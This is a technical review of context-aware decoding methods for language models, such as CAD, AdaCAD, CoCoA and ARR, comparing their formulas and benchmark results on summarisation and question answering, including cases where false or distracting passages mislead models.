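The test is therefore close to a plausibility cut-off with β = 0.25, except that it selects which tokens to reweight and deletes nothing. It detects when the model spreads its probability over several candidates, whether or not the article caused the spread. In the Argentina example, the threshold is 0.125, so "Two" and "Three" get the subtraction. "The" and the noise token keep their original weights, assuming that the vocabulary also contains far less likely tokens, as any real vocabulary does. "Three" ends up at 0.80 and the noise token at 0.005, compared with 0.33 under CAD at the same strength. But if the with-context run had given "Two" 0.85 and "Three" 0.12, COIECD would not have corrected the error.

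For LLaMA2-13B on NQ, COIECD raised exact match from 46.5% to 47.4%, compared with 46.8% for CAD. The difference was larger for FLAN-T5-3B, which scored 46.0% with ordinary decoding, 38.9% with CAD and 48.8% with COIECD. Wang and colleagues found that COIECD's average over six datasets was higher than greedy decoding's for Llama2-13B but lower for both Llama3 models they tested.

COIECD did worse on summaries, where the gains that Wang and colleagues report for AdaCAD imply that it averaged about 6 AlignScore points below greedy decoding. This may be because they lowered α to 0.5 for summaries, following earlier work. In this rule α is also the exponent for tokens inside the band, so at w = 0.5 those tokens are scored halfway between the run with the article and the run without it.

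### Adding the model's confidence

Two runs can differ because the article gave the model a clear answer or because it left the model confused, and the divergence alone doesn't separate these cases. Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025), in *CoCoA*, combine three signals:

- The Rényi divergence of order 0.5, D = −2 · log Σ √(p_0(v) · p_c(v)), which reacts more than the Jensen-Shannon divergence to changes among unlikely tokens.
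- The entropy gap, ΔH = H(p_0) − H(p_c), which is positive if the article made the model more certain.
- The peakedness, m, which is the difference between the top two probabilities in p_c.

With their settings, the exponent at each step simplifies to

w = σ(5 · log m − D − ΔH)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. According to the text of the paper, a strong conflict should push w towards 1. The formula does the opposite, since a larger D lowers w. It also never goes above 1, so it can only interpolate. In the Argentina example, m is 0.1, D is 0.15 and ΔH is −0.34, which gives w ≈ 0.00001. A program that followed this formula would ignore the article and answer "Two" from memory.

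The reported results don't look like they came from such a rule. Llama3-8B averaged 71.7% over six question-answering datasets, against 60.4% for greedy decoding and 62.5% for AdaCAD. When Khandelwal and colleagues replaced the adaptive weight with a constant 0.5, the model still scored 62.5% on NQ-Swap, well above the 47.8% of greedy decoding. Mixing in half of the context-free run should have made the model follow the altered passages less often.

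Jiang and colleagues found an explanation in CoCoA's public code, which adds 1 to the exponent and fixes the adaptive part at 0.5. By default, it therefore runs at w = 1.5, which is CAD with α = 0.5. If the original experiments also added 1, the NQ-Swap result makes sense, but the published gains can't be credited to the three signals until someone runs the formula as described. In their tests, Llama2-13B got identical scores with CoCoA and with CAD at α = 0.5, as expected from these defaults. But on questions Mistral-7B got wrong from memory, it scored 55.5% with CoCoA and 87.0% with CAD, so the two programs must also differ in some other way.

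Khandelwal and colleagues also measured how much each method reorders the vocabulary, using the rank correlation between token probabilities before and after the adjustment. For CAD, the correlation was 0.56 on passages that contradicted the model's memory and 0.57 on passages edited to agree with it, so CAD changed the ranking about as much when there was no conflict to correct. The corresponding correlations were 0.86 and 0.94 for AdaCAD, and 0.74 and 0.95 for CoCoA. These figures support varying the strength, although a correlation over the whole vocabulary mostly reflects thousands of tokens that the model would never choose.

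### Classifying the input first

Dynamic cognitive reconciliation decoding (DCRD), the method of Zhou and colleagues, tries to predict a conflict before it subtracts anything. It measures how the model divides its attention between the context and its own output in every attention head. A small trained classifier uses these measurements to label the input as conflicting or not. Inputs without conflict get greedy decoding. The rest get CAD with a strength of

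α_adj = α / (1 + k · s)

where s is the average of the attention scores and k sets how much they matter. The idea is to subtract less when the model already relies on the context. Since s lies between 0 and 1, the chosen settings of α = 1 and k = 1 keep the strength between 0.5 and 1. On ConflictKG, accuracy fell from 81.1% to 79.2% at k = 2 and 74.5% at k = 3. The printed formula for s gives the share of attention on the output, which would have to be the share on the context for the rule to work as Zhou and colleagues describe it.

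DCRD raised Llama2-7B's average score over six datasets from 56.9% to 71.4% and Llama3-8B's from 67.7% to 77.1%. AdaCAD reached 64.1% and 71.0% on the same models. Zhou and colleagues tested the parts of DCRD separately for Llama2-7B on ConflictKG. Greedy decoding scored 66.0%, and CAD at α = 1 scored 77.5%. The variable strength without the classifier scored 78.6%, and the full method scored 81.1%. Most of the gain on this dataset came from plain CAD, and the variable strength added about one point.

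The classifier needs labelled examples, and it was right 84.7% of the time. Assigning inputs at random lowered the result to 71.5%. A classifier trained on NQ-Swap and used on ConflictKG gave 76.9%, slightly less than CAD gets without a classifier. Anyone adopting the method should therefore expect to train the classifier on data from their own task. The method took 0.96 seconds per NQ-Swap question, compared with 0.50 for CAD, 0.52 for AdaCAD and 2.4 for COIECD.

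### What the divergence cannot tell

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric, so swapping the two runs leaves it unchanged. In the Argentina example, it is 0.10 when the article is right and the model's memory is out of date. It would also be 0.10 if the probabilities were reversed and a faulty article pulled the model away from a correct memory. AdaCAD pushes the output further towards the article in both cases.

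Jiang and colleagues tested whether simple signals could distinguish passages that corrected a model's memory from passages that corrupted it. Checking whether the two runs had different top tokens was barely better than chance. A divergence above 0.5 did somewhat better, and signals that compared the two runs' confidence did best. Comparing confidence can still favour the wrong answer. In the Argentina example, the context-free run gives its top token a probability of 0.8 and the with-context run gives its own only 0.5, even though the article is right. Some newer rules use confidence to decide when to return to the prior.

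### Choosing settings on held-out data

The best subtraction strength varies with the model, the prompt and the share of documents that contradict what the model learned in training, so published values are only starting points.

1. Collect a few hundred examples from the real task, with the documents the system will actually supply, and set some aside for a final test. A tuning set made only of altered passages, like NQ-Swap, will favour a strength that is too high for ordinary use.
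2. Tune the prompt and temperature for ordinary decoding with the context. CAD should have to beat the best simple alternative.
3. Set β to 0.1 and try α at 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 with greedy decoding. If the final system will sample, repeat the comparison with T = 1 + α, so that a sharper distribution doesn't pass for better grounding.
4. Score the outputs both for support in the document and for correctness or coverage, and record their length. For short answers, use a score that tolerates extra words alongside exact match, to tell wrong answers from ones that run on.
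5. Count the outputs that each setting repairs and the ones it spoils. With 400 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 points, so a small difference in averages may be chance. Comparing the same questions under two settings gives a clearer answer.
6. Take the smallest α that does about as well as the best one, then try β at 0.05 and 0.2. If α = 0 does equally well, leave the subtraction out.
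7. Test AdaCAD or another variable rule against this tuned version of CAD, and keep it only if it wins.
8. Run the chosen settings once on the examples set aside in step 1. Repeat the search after any change of model, since a strength of 0.5 cost Llama2-13B about 6 points in the sweep on questions it got wrong from memory, and Qwen2.5-7B 31.

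## Measured effects on summaries and question answering

Shi and colleagues first tested CAD in 2023 on eight models with up to 30 billion parameters. Six were base models, trained only to continue text, from the OPT, GPT-Neo and LLaMA families. The other two were FLAN-T5 models with instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as requests. CAD did well in almost all of these tests. In later tests with newer models and greedy decoding, it improved scores on news summaries much less and mostly lowered them on ordinary questions.

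### News summaries in 2023

The models summarised articles from CNN-DM and XSum using top-p sampling, first from their ordinary distribution and then from CAD's at α = 0.5. CAD scored higher for every model on both datasets on ROUGE-L, FactKB and BERT-P, which compares texts by the meaning of their words. The table shows the ordinary score, then CAD's, for the largest model in each family.

| Model | CNN-DM, ROUGE-L | CNN-DM, FactKB | XSum, ROUGE-L | XSum, FactKB |
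|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-30B | 22.2 → 28.4 | 81.7 → 87.0 | 17.4 → 19.5 | 38.2 → 45.6 |
| GPT-Neo-20B | 18.7 → 24.5 | 68.3 → 77.5 | 14.9 → 19.0 | 42.2 → 63.3 |
| LLaMA-30B | 25.8 → 31.8 | 76.8 → 87.8 | 18.7 → 22.0 | 47.7 → 66.4 |
| FLAN-T5-11B | 25.4 → 27.1 | 90.4 → 93.1 | 19.4 → 20.0 | 29.8 → 35.0 |

The 14.3% gain in factuality reported in the abstract is LLaMA-30B's 11-point rise on CNN-DM as a percentage of its starting score. The instruction-tuned models gained much less than the base models. On XSum, FactKB rose by an average of 16 points for the six base models and 4.6 for the two FLAN-T5 models.

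### The replication with queries

*Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (Xu, 2023) later repeated the news tests with eight models of 3 to 11 billion parameters and added two datasets in which the summary has to answer a question. The questions are about public debates in Debatepedia and biomedical research in PubMedQA. Both ordinary decoding and CAD used sampling again. The table gives averages over the eight models, where α = 0 is ordinary decoding.

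| Dataset | ROUGE-L, α = 0 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 | FactKB, α = 0 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-DM | 25.8 | 27.4 | 27.3 | 85.2 | 88.4 | 87.7 |
| XSum | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.4 | 50.1 | 58.0 | 58.1 |
| Debatepedia | 13.8 | 13.1 | 13.0 | 32.7 | 38.1 | 38.7 |
| PubMedQA | 24.0 | 23.4 | 23.1 | 89.1 | 91.7 | 93.3 |

The news results broadly support the original ones, with smaller gains. On the two query datasets, FactKB rose while ROUGE-L fell, and both changes grew with α. The largest FLAN-T5 model had the sharpest trade-off. On Debatepedia at α = 0.3, its FactKB score rose from 33.9 to 43.0 and its ROUGE-L fell from 18.6 to 14.5. Xu suggests that the human-written answers in these datasets paraphrase heavily, so staying close to the document makes a summary resemble them less. The summaries may also have left out something the question asked for, and neither score shows which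 explanation is correct.

For six of the eight models, the PubMedQA prompt that Xu prints for the context-free run still contains the document. This is probably a misprint, because CAD would be the same as ordinary sampling if the two runs were identical, but LLaMA-7B's FactKB score rose from 79.5 to 86.4 with CAD.

Xu also timed the method on a single graphics card. On CNN-DM, ordinary decoding took 0.042 seconds per token, and CAD took 0.077 seconds when its two model runs were done one after the other.

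### How much of the gain comes from less randomness

These summary tests use sampling both with and without CAD, so part of the gain may come from CAD sharpening the output distribution, which a lower temperature would also do.

A small example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that at every step of a 56-token summary, the model gives one good token a probability of 0.8 and ten bad ones 0.02 each. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps the good token and five bad ones, so it picks a bad token 11% of the time, or about six times per summary. Suppose also that the context-free run gives all eleven tokens the same probability, so it provides no information about which ones are bad. CAD at α = 0.5 still raises the good token's probability to 0.96, and top-p then keeps only that token. Greedy decoding would produce the same summary without the context-free run.

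Real context-free runs are less uniform than this. The sharpening is strongest where the article makes the model much more certain. If base models have flatter distributions than instruction-tuned ones, they may also gain more from it. That would fit the small gains for FLAN-T5, although those models may simply have been better at following the article already.

The example summaries in the 2023 paper have the same ambiguity. One article reports the death of an Irish actor named Lally. Ordinary sampling produced "Westminister actor Pat Lally" and gave his age as 82, while CAD produced "best known for Glenroe and Ballykissangel", which the article supports. The invented age might have come from a strong prior or from chance in sampling.

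### Summaries with greedy decoding

Greedy decoding removes this problem. If CAD beats ordinary decoding when both are greedy, the improvement must come from a change in the ranking.

Wang and colleagues made this comparison in 2024 while testing AdaCAD, the variant that sets the strength from the divergence between the two runs. They first measured the difference between sampling and greedy decoding. With Llama3-70B on CNN-DM, ROUGE-L was 17.48 for top-p sampling and 23.47 for greedy decoding. This 6-point gap is as large as CAD's gain for LLaMA-30B in the 2023 tests.

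The greedy score in this check doesn't match the 24.93 reported for greedy decoding in their main results. Both it and the BERT-P score match the results for COIECD, another CAD variant, so the researchers may have run the check with COIECD instead of ordinary decoding. Either way, the check shows that randomness alone can lower ROUGE-L by several points.

They then compared greedy CAD at α = 0.5 with ordinary greedy decoding. The table shows the change in each score. AlignScore, like FactKB, measures faithfulness.

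| Model | CNN-DM, ROUGE-L | CNN-DM, AlignScore | XSum, ROUGE-L | XSum, AlignScore | TofuEval, AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | +0.6 | +1.7 | +1.4 | −2.8 | +14.3 |
| Llama3-8B | −0.3 | +1.1 | +0.6 | +3.2 | +15.2 |
| Llama3-70B | −0.2 | −0.4 | +0.2 | −0.9 | +7.3 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.9 | +9.8 | +4.1 | +26.2 | +4.6 |
| Llama3-70B-Instruct | +0.5 | +0.3 | −2.3 | +4.1 | +1.3 |

On CNN-DM, the average change in ROUGE-L is almost exactly zero, compared with a gain of 4.3 points across the eight models in the 2023 study. The two studies used different models and prompts, which may explain some of the difference, but randomness probably explains a good part of it. AlignScore rose slightly on average for most models, but it rose much more for Mistral-7B on XSum. With greedy decoding, that model scored only 58.8, while the others scored between 82 and 86. CAD brought it up to their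 level, so CAD may have repaired a failure specific to that model and prompt.

The gains on TofuEval are much larger. The task is to summarise media interviews and meetings with a focus on a given topic, and about a quarter of the topics are marginal to the conversation. For those, CAD raised AlignScore by 7 to 23 points. The source contains little about a marginal topic, so the model may fall back on what such texts usually say. For example, when Llama3-70B summarised a council meeting's discussion of "Fiscal Year 2016" under greedy decoding, it added that the report "provides a summary of the City's financial performance", which Wang and colleagues marked as unsupported. A context-free run with the same topic in its prompt would probably favour that sentence too, which is the situation CAD is designed for.

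However, CAD's summary of that meeting was poor. It copied a line of the transcript almost word for word and then invented a speech by the city manager. Copying improves scores like AlignScore, and TofuEval has no reference summaries that would reveal it, so it's unclear from this dataset how much of the gain came from better summaries.

### Long answers and the 2026 summary test

Khandelwal and colleagues tested greedy CAD on long answers to questions, using three instruction-tuned models from 2024 and five datasets that supply the relevant documents. They measured faithfulness with MiniCheck, which checks each statement against the documents. Averaged over the datasets, CAD raised faithfulness by 0.9 points for Llama-3.1-70B, 0.3 for Mistral-NeMo-12B and 1.7 for Llama-3.1-8B. (These averages are recalculated from the scores for each dataset, because two of the printed averages don't match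 them.) All 15 quality scores, which measure overlap with reference answers or the share of expected claims that the answer includes, fell by 0.4 to 1.7 points.

Their paper also lists greedy and CAD scores for news summaries and short answers. These scores are identical to Wang and colleagues', so they don't count as a second test.

The most recent summary test, from April 2026, went back to sampling. Zhang and colleagues used top-p for every method and left ordinary decoding out of their main comparisons, so those comparisons can't show whether CAD helps. Their rankings of CAD and AdaCAD also differ from those under greedy decoding. With Llama 3 8B on CNN-DM, CAD had a ROUGE-L of 35.9 and AdaCAD 21.8, while under greedy decoding the base version of that model scored 24.9 with CAD and 25.4 with AdaCAD. CAD's sharper distribution could explain a lead under sampling, but it should also help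 on NQ-Swap, where CAD scored 58.5% and AdaCAD 86.5%. In Wang and colleagues' greedy test of the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, CAD was ahead on NQ-Swap, with 71.2% against 67.4%. Randomness can't easily explain both reversals, so the two groups' implementations or prompts probably differ.

Zhang and colleagues had three annotators rate faithfulness, and AdaCAD's outputs scored 4.03 out of 5 while CAD's scored 3.82. However, CAD had the higher FactKB score on CNN-DM for all three models. Half of the rated examples came from NQ-Swap, where AdaCAD was far more accurate, so the ratings don't show which method produces more faithful summaries.

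No published test appears to have tried CAD on summaries with a model released in 2025 or 2026.

### Question answering in 2023

The 2023 question-answering tests used greedy decoding both with and without CAD, so the objection about randomness doesn't apply to them. Each question came with a passage, and CAD used α = 1. The scores are exact match, again with ordinary decoding first.

| Model | MemoTrap | NQ | NQ-Swap |
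|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-30B | 28.4 → 41.0 | 29.4 → 35.5 | 14.7 → 29.0 |
| GPT-Neo-20B | 37.1 → 57.3 | 22.8 → 32.1 | 16.1 → 36.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 25.8 → 50.6 | 23.8 → 34.0 | 9.6 → 37.7 |
| FLAN-T5-11B | 82.0 → 88.7 | 85.5 → 82.5 | 73.0 → 77.1 |

CAD almost quadrupled LLaMA-30B's score on NQ-Swap. It also raised the scores of all six base models by 3 to 11 points on ordinary NQ, where the passages are unaltered. Only the two FLAN-T5 models lost accuracy on ordinary NQ. Shi and colleagues attribute this to FLAN-T5's instruction tuning, which included NQ.

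### Retests on ordinary questions

Later tests reproduced the gain on NQ-Swap. Wang and colleagues found that CAD at α = 1 raised accuracy by an average of 23 points for the four base models they tested. The average gain for the instruction-tuned versions was 10 points, because most of them already followed the altered passages more often than the base models did without CAD.

The gain on ordinary NQ disappeared in later tests. Wang and colleagues found losses for all four base models in 2024, and Jiang and colleagues found larger losses in June 2026. Both groups used passages containing the right answer, greedy decoding and α = 1. The table gives exact match on NQ.

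| Model | 2024, greedy | 2024, CAD | 2026, greedy | 2026, CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 44.3 | 37.9 | 46.5 | 30.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 44.6 | 36.0 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.6 | 21.0 | 39.3 | 15.8 |
| Llama3-70B | 44.1 | 34.1 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | – | 60.4 | 21.9 |
| Llama2-13B, chat | 35.8 | 39.5 | 20.6 | 13.9 |
| Llama3-8B, instruct | 40.3 | 39.4 | 31.1 | 21.2 |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 42.9 | 42.6 | 35.5 | 26.1 |
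| Llama3-70B, instruct | 40.8 | 42.3 | – | – |

The 2026 retest also covered TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TabMWP. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and TabMWP questions require arithmetic on small tables. CAD scored lower than greedy decoding for every base model on all three datasets. On TriviaQA, for example, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.2% with greedy decoding and 7.0% with CAD.

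AdaCAD stayed close to greedy decoding on NQ in the retest. Its average lead of 2.4 points in the 2024 tests came almost entirely from NQ-Swap, which uses altered passages. Without NQ-Swap, the lead shrinks to 0.2 points.

### Why the results reversed

Much of the drop in scores comes from the strength, α. Shi and colleagues chose α = 1 for conflict tasks, and ordinary datasets contain fewer conflicts. Wang and colleagues tuned α separately on each of five ordinary datasets, using 500 validation questions per dataset. Llama3-8B averaged 62.9% with greedy decoding, 43.3% with CAD at α = 1, and 59.2% with CAD at the tuned strengths, which were 0.25 or 0.5. Tuning recovered about four fifths of the loss, but CAD still scored below greedy decoding on all five datasets. Setting α to 0 is the same as greedy decoding and would have scored higher, so they apparently left that value out of the search.

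A strength of 1 can't be the only reason for the reversal, because the older base models gained on NQ at the same strength. Another likely reason is that newer models make better use of a passage, which leaves CAD less to correct. LLaMA-30B with CAD reached 34.0% on NQ, well below the 44% to 47% that the smaller Llama2-13B later reached without CAD. FLAN-T5's loss in the 2023 tests fits this explanation, whether or not its training on NQ was the cause.

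However, a low starting score doesn't guarantee a gain. In the 2026 retest, Llama3-8B started at 31.6%, close to OPT-30B's 29.4% in 2023, but CAD halved Llama3-8B's score and raised OPT-30B's by 6 points. Without CAD, Llama3-8B's average F1, which measures word overlap, was 47.7, so many of its answers that failed exact match must have been partly right, perhaps with extra words. Better use of the passage wouldn't necessarily fix those answers.

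The prompt seems to matter too. CAD lowered the instruction-tuned Llama3-8B's score by less than one point in the 2024 tests and by ten in the 2026 retest. Wang and colleagues put the passage first and then told the model to use only "the references listed above". Jiang and colleagues put the instruction before the passage. Both groups removed the instruction along with the passage in the context-free run, so its removal can't explain the difference between their results. Even without CAD, the base version of Llama3-8B scored 85.7% on TriviaQA in 2024 and 54.4% in 2026, a larger difference than most of CAD's reported effects. Prompt order may account for some of it, as may details of scoring or where each program cut off the answer.

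Finally, exact match penalises long answers. This is clearest for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, which answers in full sentences. The model scored 0.9% on NQ with greedy decoding and 4.6% with CAD, but neither score is a good measure of how often it found the answer.

Jiang and colleagues therefore also report F1, which fell on NQ from 47.7 to 30.7 for Llama3-8B and from 59.6 to 48.1 for Llama2-13B. But extra words lower F1 too. If the reference is one word and the output is a correct 20-word sentence, precision is 1/20 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.095. A large fall in F1 can therefore come from wrong answers or from correct answers with extra words.

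In examples from Jiang and colleagues at α = 1, Llama3-8B kept writing after a correct answer, while Mistral-7B's output broke down into filler and scraps of web pages. Part of Llama3-8B's measured loss may therefore come from the extra text, while Mistral-7B's losses are more likely to be real failures.

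## When the context is wrong or adds nothing

CAD boosts whatever the context made more likely. A false passage raises the probability of a wrong answer just as a true passage raises that of a right one, so CAD assumes the context is accurate. NQ-Swap can't test this assumption because it counts the altered answer as correct.

Jiang and colleagues asked four models for the capital of France, with and without a passage that named Lyon. All four answered "Paris" without the passage. With it, they answered "Lyon" under greedy decoding, CAD and three variants of CAD.

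### Past the reversal point

Suppose the context-free run gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90 and "Lyon" 0.02, and the false passage changes these to 0.30 and 0.60. The preference switches from "Paris" to "Lyon" at w = 0.85, by the reversal formula. The odds in favour of "Lyon" are 2 to 1 at w = 1, 19 to 1 at w = 1.5 and 180 to 1 at w = 2.

Whenever a passage changes the model's first choice from right to wrong, the reversal point lies below 1, so every w above 1 makes the error worse.

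The deeper error doesn't change this token under greedy decoding, because "Lyon" already ranks first at w = 1. Under sampling, however, the chance of drawing "Paris" falls from 30% at w = 1 to about 0.5% at w = 2, if a single third token holds all the remaining probability.

CAD can also cause the error itself if the passage only partly shifts the model's prediction. Suppose the passage had left "Paris" at 0.60 and raised "Lyon" only to 0.30. Ordinary greedy decoding would still answer "Paris", but CAD would answer "Lyon" at any strength above 0.22.

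### Testing what the model knows first

Whether a passage corrects or corrupts a model's answer depends on what the model would have answered without it, which differs between models. In June 2026, Jiang and colleagues introduced TriState-Bench, which tests each model's memory before assigning it any passages.

1. The researchers collected 6,471 facts about people, places and scientific terms, starting from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. Each fact has three differently worded questions, a passage with the right answer and a passage with a wrong answer of the same type.
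2. The model answers the three questions without a passage, once with greedy decoding and then several times with sampling. A fact counts as known if the model reliably gets all three questions right, and as mistaken if it reliably gets all three wrong. The researchers drop the rest.
3. They combine the known and mistaken facts with passages to form three groups, and sample 400 questions for each.

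| Group | Model's memory | Passage |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | wrong | right |
| Resistance | right | wrong |
| Agreement | right | right |

The benchmark leaves out cases where both the model's memory and the passage are wrong, because no weighting of the two runs could be expected to produce the right answer. The sweep of CAD strengths described earlier used questions from the correction and agreement groups.

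The next table gives exact match on the resistance group. The passage's influence increases from left to right, starting from none.

| Model | No passage, w = 0 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | Greedy, w = 1 | AdaCAD | CAD, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 91.5 | 71.0 | 42.5 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 71.8 | 45.0 | 28.5 | 5.3 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3 | 36.5 | 12.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
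| Llama2-13B | 94.3 | 62.8 | 29.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

Every existing contrastive method scored below 3.5%, but greedy decoding scored only 1% to 5%, so the subtraction could have lowered scores by at most 5 points. Most of the loss came from putting a false passage in the prompt, although Jiang and colleagues present the result as a failure of extrapolation. A small fixed w doesn't solve the problem, because at w = 0.25 the models scored only 2% to 12% on the correction group, where the passage is right.

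Other small models are similarly easy to mislead. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports tests of a Llama, a Phi and a Qwen model on passages with a planted false answer. When the models answered at all, 59.6% of their answers repeated the false answer and only 4.3% gave the right one from memory.

The prompt in TriState-Bench makes the low scores less surprising. It tells the model to answer "using only the references listed below", so a model that answers "Lyon" has followed its instructions, even though this counts as a failure in the resistance score.

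Exact match also scores a refusal the same as a false answer, which hides some of the harm from subtraction. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, counted the two separately. Their benchmark, GRACE, keeps a question fixed and changes only the facts in its context. In 267 cases, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct knew the answer but received a false context. An ordinary prompt, CAD and AdaCAD each led to the right answer in only 11% to 13% of these cases. The ordinary prompt led to a wrong answer in 19.9%, CAD in 47.9% and AdaCAD in 69.7%. In most of the rest, the model declined to answer.

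CAD and AdaCAD thus mainly turned refusals into false answers. Some of this may be due to prompt wording, because AdaCAD used its own prompt. When the context was right, AdaCAD did better than every other method compared. Its percentage of correct answers minus its percentage of wrong answers was 66.8, against 55.7 for the ordinary prompt.

### Letting the exponent fall below 1

Jiang and colleagues' own decoding rule, Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR), can move towards the prior as well as away from it. At each step, a gate compares the highest probability in the with-context run to the highest in the context-free run. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the runs, scaled from 0 to 1, then sets how far w moves from 1:

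w = 1 + JSD if max p_c > max p_0

w = 1 − JSD otherwise

In the Lyon example, the top probabilities are 0.60 with the passage and 0.90 without it, so w falls below 1. The divergence is 0.36, which gives w = 0.64. This is below the reversal point of 0.85, so ARR answers "Paris".

In the Argentina example, the model is again more confident without the document, so w is 0.90 and ARR outputs "Two". The model's memorized answer is correct for France but outdated for Argentina, and the gate receives no information that could distinguish the two cases.

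ARR also fails when a false passage makes the model more confident than it was without the passage. ARR then extrapolates towards the false answer, as AdaCAD does. Clearly written false passages probably have this effect often, which would explain why ARR still gets most resistance questions wrong. The table shows exact match with greedy decoding, then with ARR.

| Model | Correction | Resistance | Agreement | NQ |
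|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 59.5 → 75.0 | 4.5 → 33.3 | 64.8 → 76.8 | 31.6 → 36.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.3 → 88.0 | 5.3 → 22.5 | 82.8 → 82.0 | 39.3 → 36.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5 → 85.8 | 1.0 → 15.8 | 86.0 → 88.3 | 60.4 → 48.4 |
| Llama2-13B | 86.5 → 84.3 | 1.8 → 17.0 | 93.8 → 93.8 | 46.5 → 43.4 |

Three of the four models lost 2 to 4 points on correction, although according to the paper's abstract, resistance improved with no loss on correction or agreement. The fourth model, Llama3-8B, improved on every measure. It had also improved on correction and agreement at a fixed w of 0.75, so part of its gain may come from mixing in the context-free run rather than from choosing when to mix it in.

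The largest loss is on NQ, where the passages are right and resisting them doesn't help. Qwen2.5-7B dropped 12 points there, but only 3 with AdaCAD. The headline averages partly hide this loss because they include TriState-Bench, where a third of the questions come with a false passage.

Jiang and colleagues also replaced the divergence with a constant of 0.5 and kept the gate. Qwen2.5-7B then averaged 59.9 on TriState-Bench, compared with 63.3 for full ARR and 58.8 for greedy decoding. They conclude that the direction of the adjustment matters more than its size, but the gate with a constant size accounts for only about 1 of the 4.4 points that ARR gained over greedy decoding.

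Whether ARR helps overall depends on how often passages are wrong. On questions where Qwen2.5-7B's memory and the passage disagree and one of them is right, ARR loses 3.75 points when the passage is right and gains 14.75 when it is wrong, so it helps overall if more than about 20% of these passages are wrong. The break-even share is 16% for Mistral-7B and 13% for Llama2-13B. It rises to 63% for the chat version of Llama2-13B, where ARR loses 17.8 points when the passage is right and gains 10.5 when it is wrong.

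Pham Van and Tran state the general principle behind this calculation. If π is the share of contexts that are right, a rule that ignores π has an expected score of

S(π) = π · S(1) + (1 − π) · S(0)

where S(1) is its score on right contexts and S(0) its score on wrong ones. This is a straight line in π. CAD's line is high where nearly all contexts are right and low elsewhere, while answering from memory has the opposite pattern. A decision-maker who knows π can switch to whichever line is higher. The argument assumes that only the share of right contexts differs between uses, and not the kinds of errors the contexts contain.

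### Passages that should change nothing

A retrieved passage is often on the right subject but doesn't answer the question. CAD doesn't change the prediction if the passage has no effect on it, but a passage on a related subject usually has some effect. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) calls it neutral regression when a model stops giving a correct answer although the context doesn't justify the change.

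In one example, the question is when the United States normalised relations with China. The model correctly answered January 1, 1979 from memory. After receiving a passage that mentioned a major announcement in 1978, it answered "1978" under ordinary decoding, CAD, AdaCAD and CoCoA.

In another example, the question is who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, and the passage gives the answer, Michael Gambon. Ordinary decoding kept the right answer, but the three contrastive methods changed it to "Richard Harris", the first actor. The model already favoured Gambon without the passage, so the passage could raise the probability of his name only slightly, which gave the name a low PMI.

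Tao and Agrawal built three test sets from NQ questions. One adds passages that restate the right answer, another adds distractors, and the third, which they call helpful, pairs questions the model had got wrong with passages that contain the answer. They class the distractors as neutral, but most of them include a specific wrong answer. For a question about when the Articles of Confederation took effect (March 1781), the distractor gives 1780 as the year all the states had ratified them. A model that answers "1780" has followed a misleading passage, much as in the resistance group of TriState-Bench.

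Their method, No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding (NWCAD), chooses between three predictions at every step:

- It uses the context-free run (w = 0) if the divergence between the runs is at most 0.3 and the top token of the context-free run leads the next one by at least 0.30.
- Failing that, it uses the with-context run (w = 1) if that run's top token leads by at least 0.05.
- If neither condition holds, it uses a contrastive rule, by default CoCoA.

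If NWCAD picks the context-free run at every step, greedy decoding produces exactly the answer the model would have given without the context. The method guarantees a result that is no worse only in this sense, and it also keeps the model's original answer when that answer is wrong. In the Argentina example, the divergence is about 0.10 and "Two" leads by 0.70 without the article, so NWCAD ignores the article and answers "Two".

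NWCAD rarely used its contrastive branch, CoCoA. Across six datasets, it took 38% to 75% of tokens from the context-free run, 24% to 60% from the with-context run, and only 1% to 2% from CoCoA. Tao and Agrawal conclude that choosing between the two runs matters more than blending them. To check this, they replaced the contrastive branch with the with-context run. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B on 100 questions per dataset.

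| Dataset | No context | Ordinary, with context | NWCAD without contrast | NWCAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restated answer | 48 | 83 | 85 | 85 |
| Distractor | 50 | 29 | 31 | 31 |
| Helpful | 8 | 64 | 62 | 62 |
| NQ-Swap | 0 | 52 | 52 | 51 |

Removing the subtraction changed only one score, by one question. But NWCAD as a whole also stayed within two points of ordinary decoding on every dataset. The distractors lowered ordinary decoding's score by 21 points, and NWCAD recovered only 2 of them, which could easily be chance on 100 questions.

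In the main results, Llama-3.1-8B scores 66.0% on distractors with NWCAD, compared with 36.2% for ordinary decoding and 60.4% without context. A sweep of one threshold in the appendix, which includes the setting used for the main results, gives 30.0%. Different samples of questions may explain part of the gap, but 36 points is a large difference. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, NWCAD scored 52.2%, ordinary decoding 51.3%, and the model without context 40.8%. By that measure the distractors helped, so there was no loss for NWCAD to prevent.

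Tao and Agrawal also chose the thresholds on the same restated, distractor and helpful questions they used for evaluation. They did this with Llama-3.1-8B, so the results for the other models are a somewhat fairer test. For Ministral-3-8B, NWCAD raised accuracy on the distractor questions from 34.2% to 40.0%, compared with 36.2% without context.

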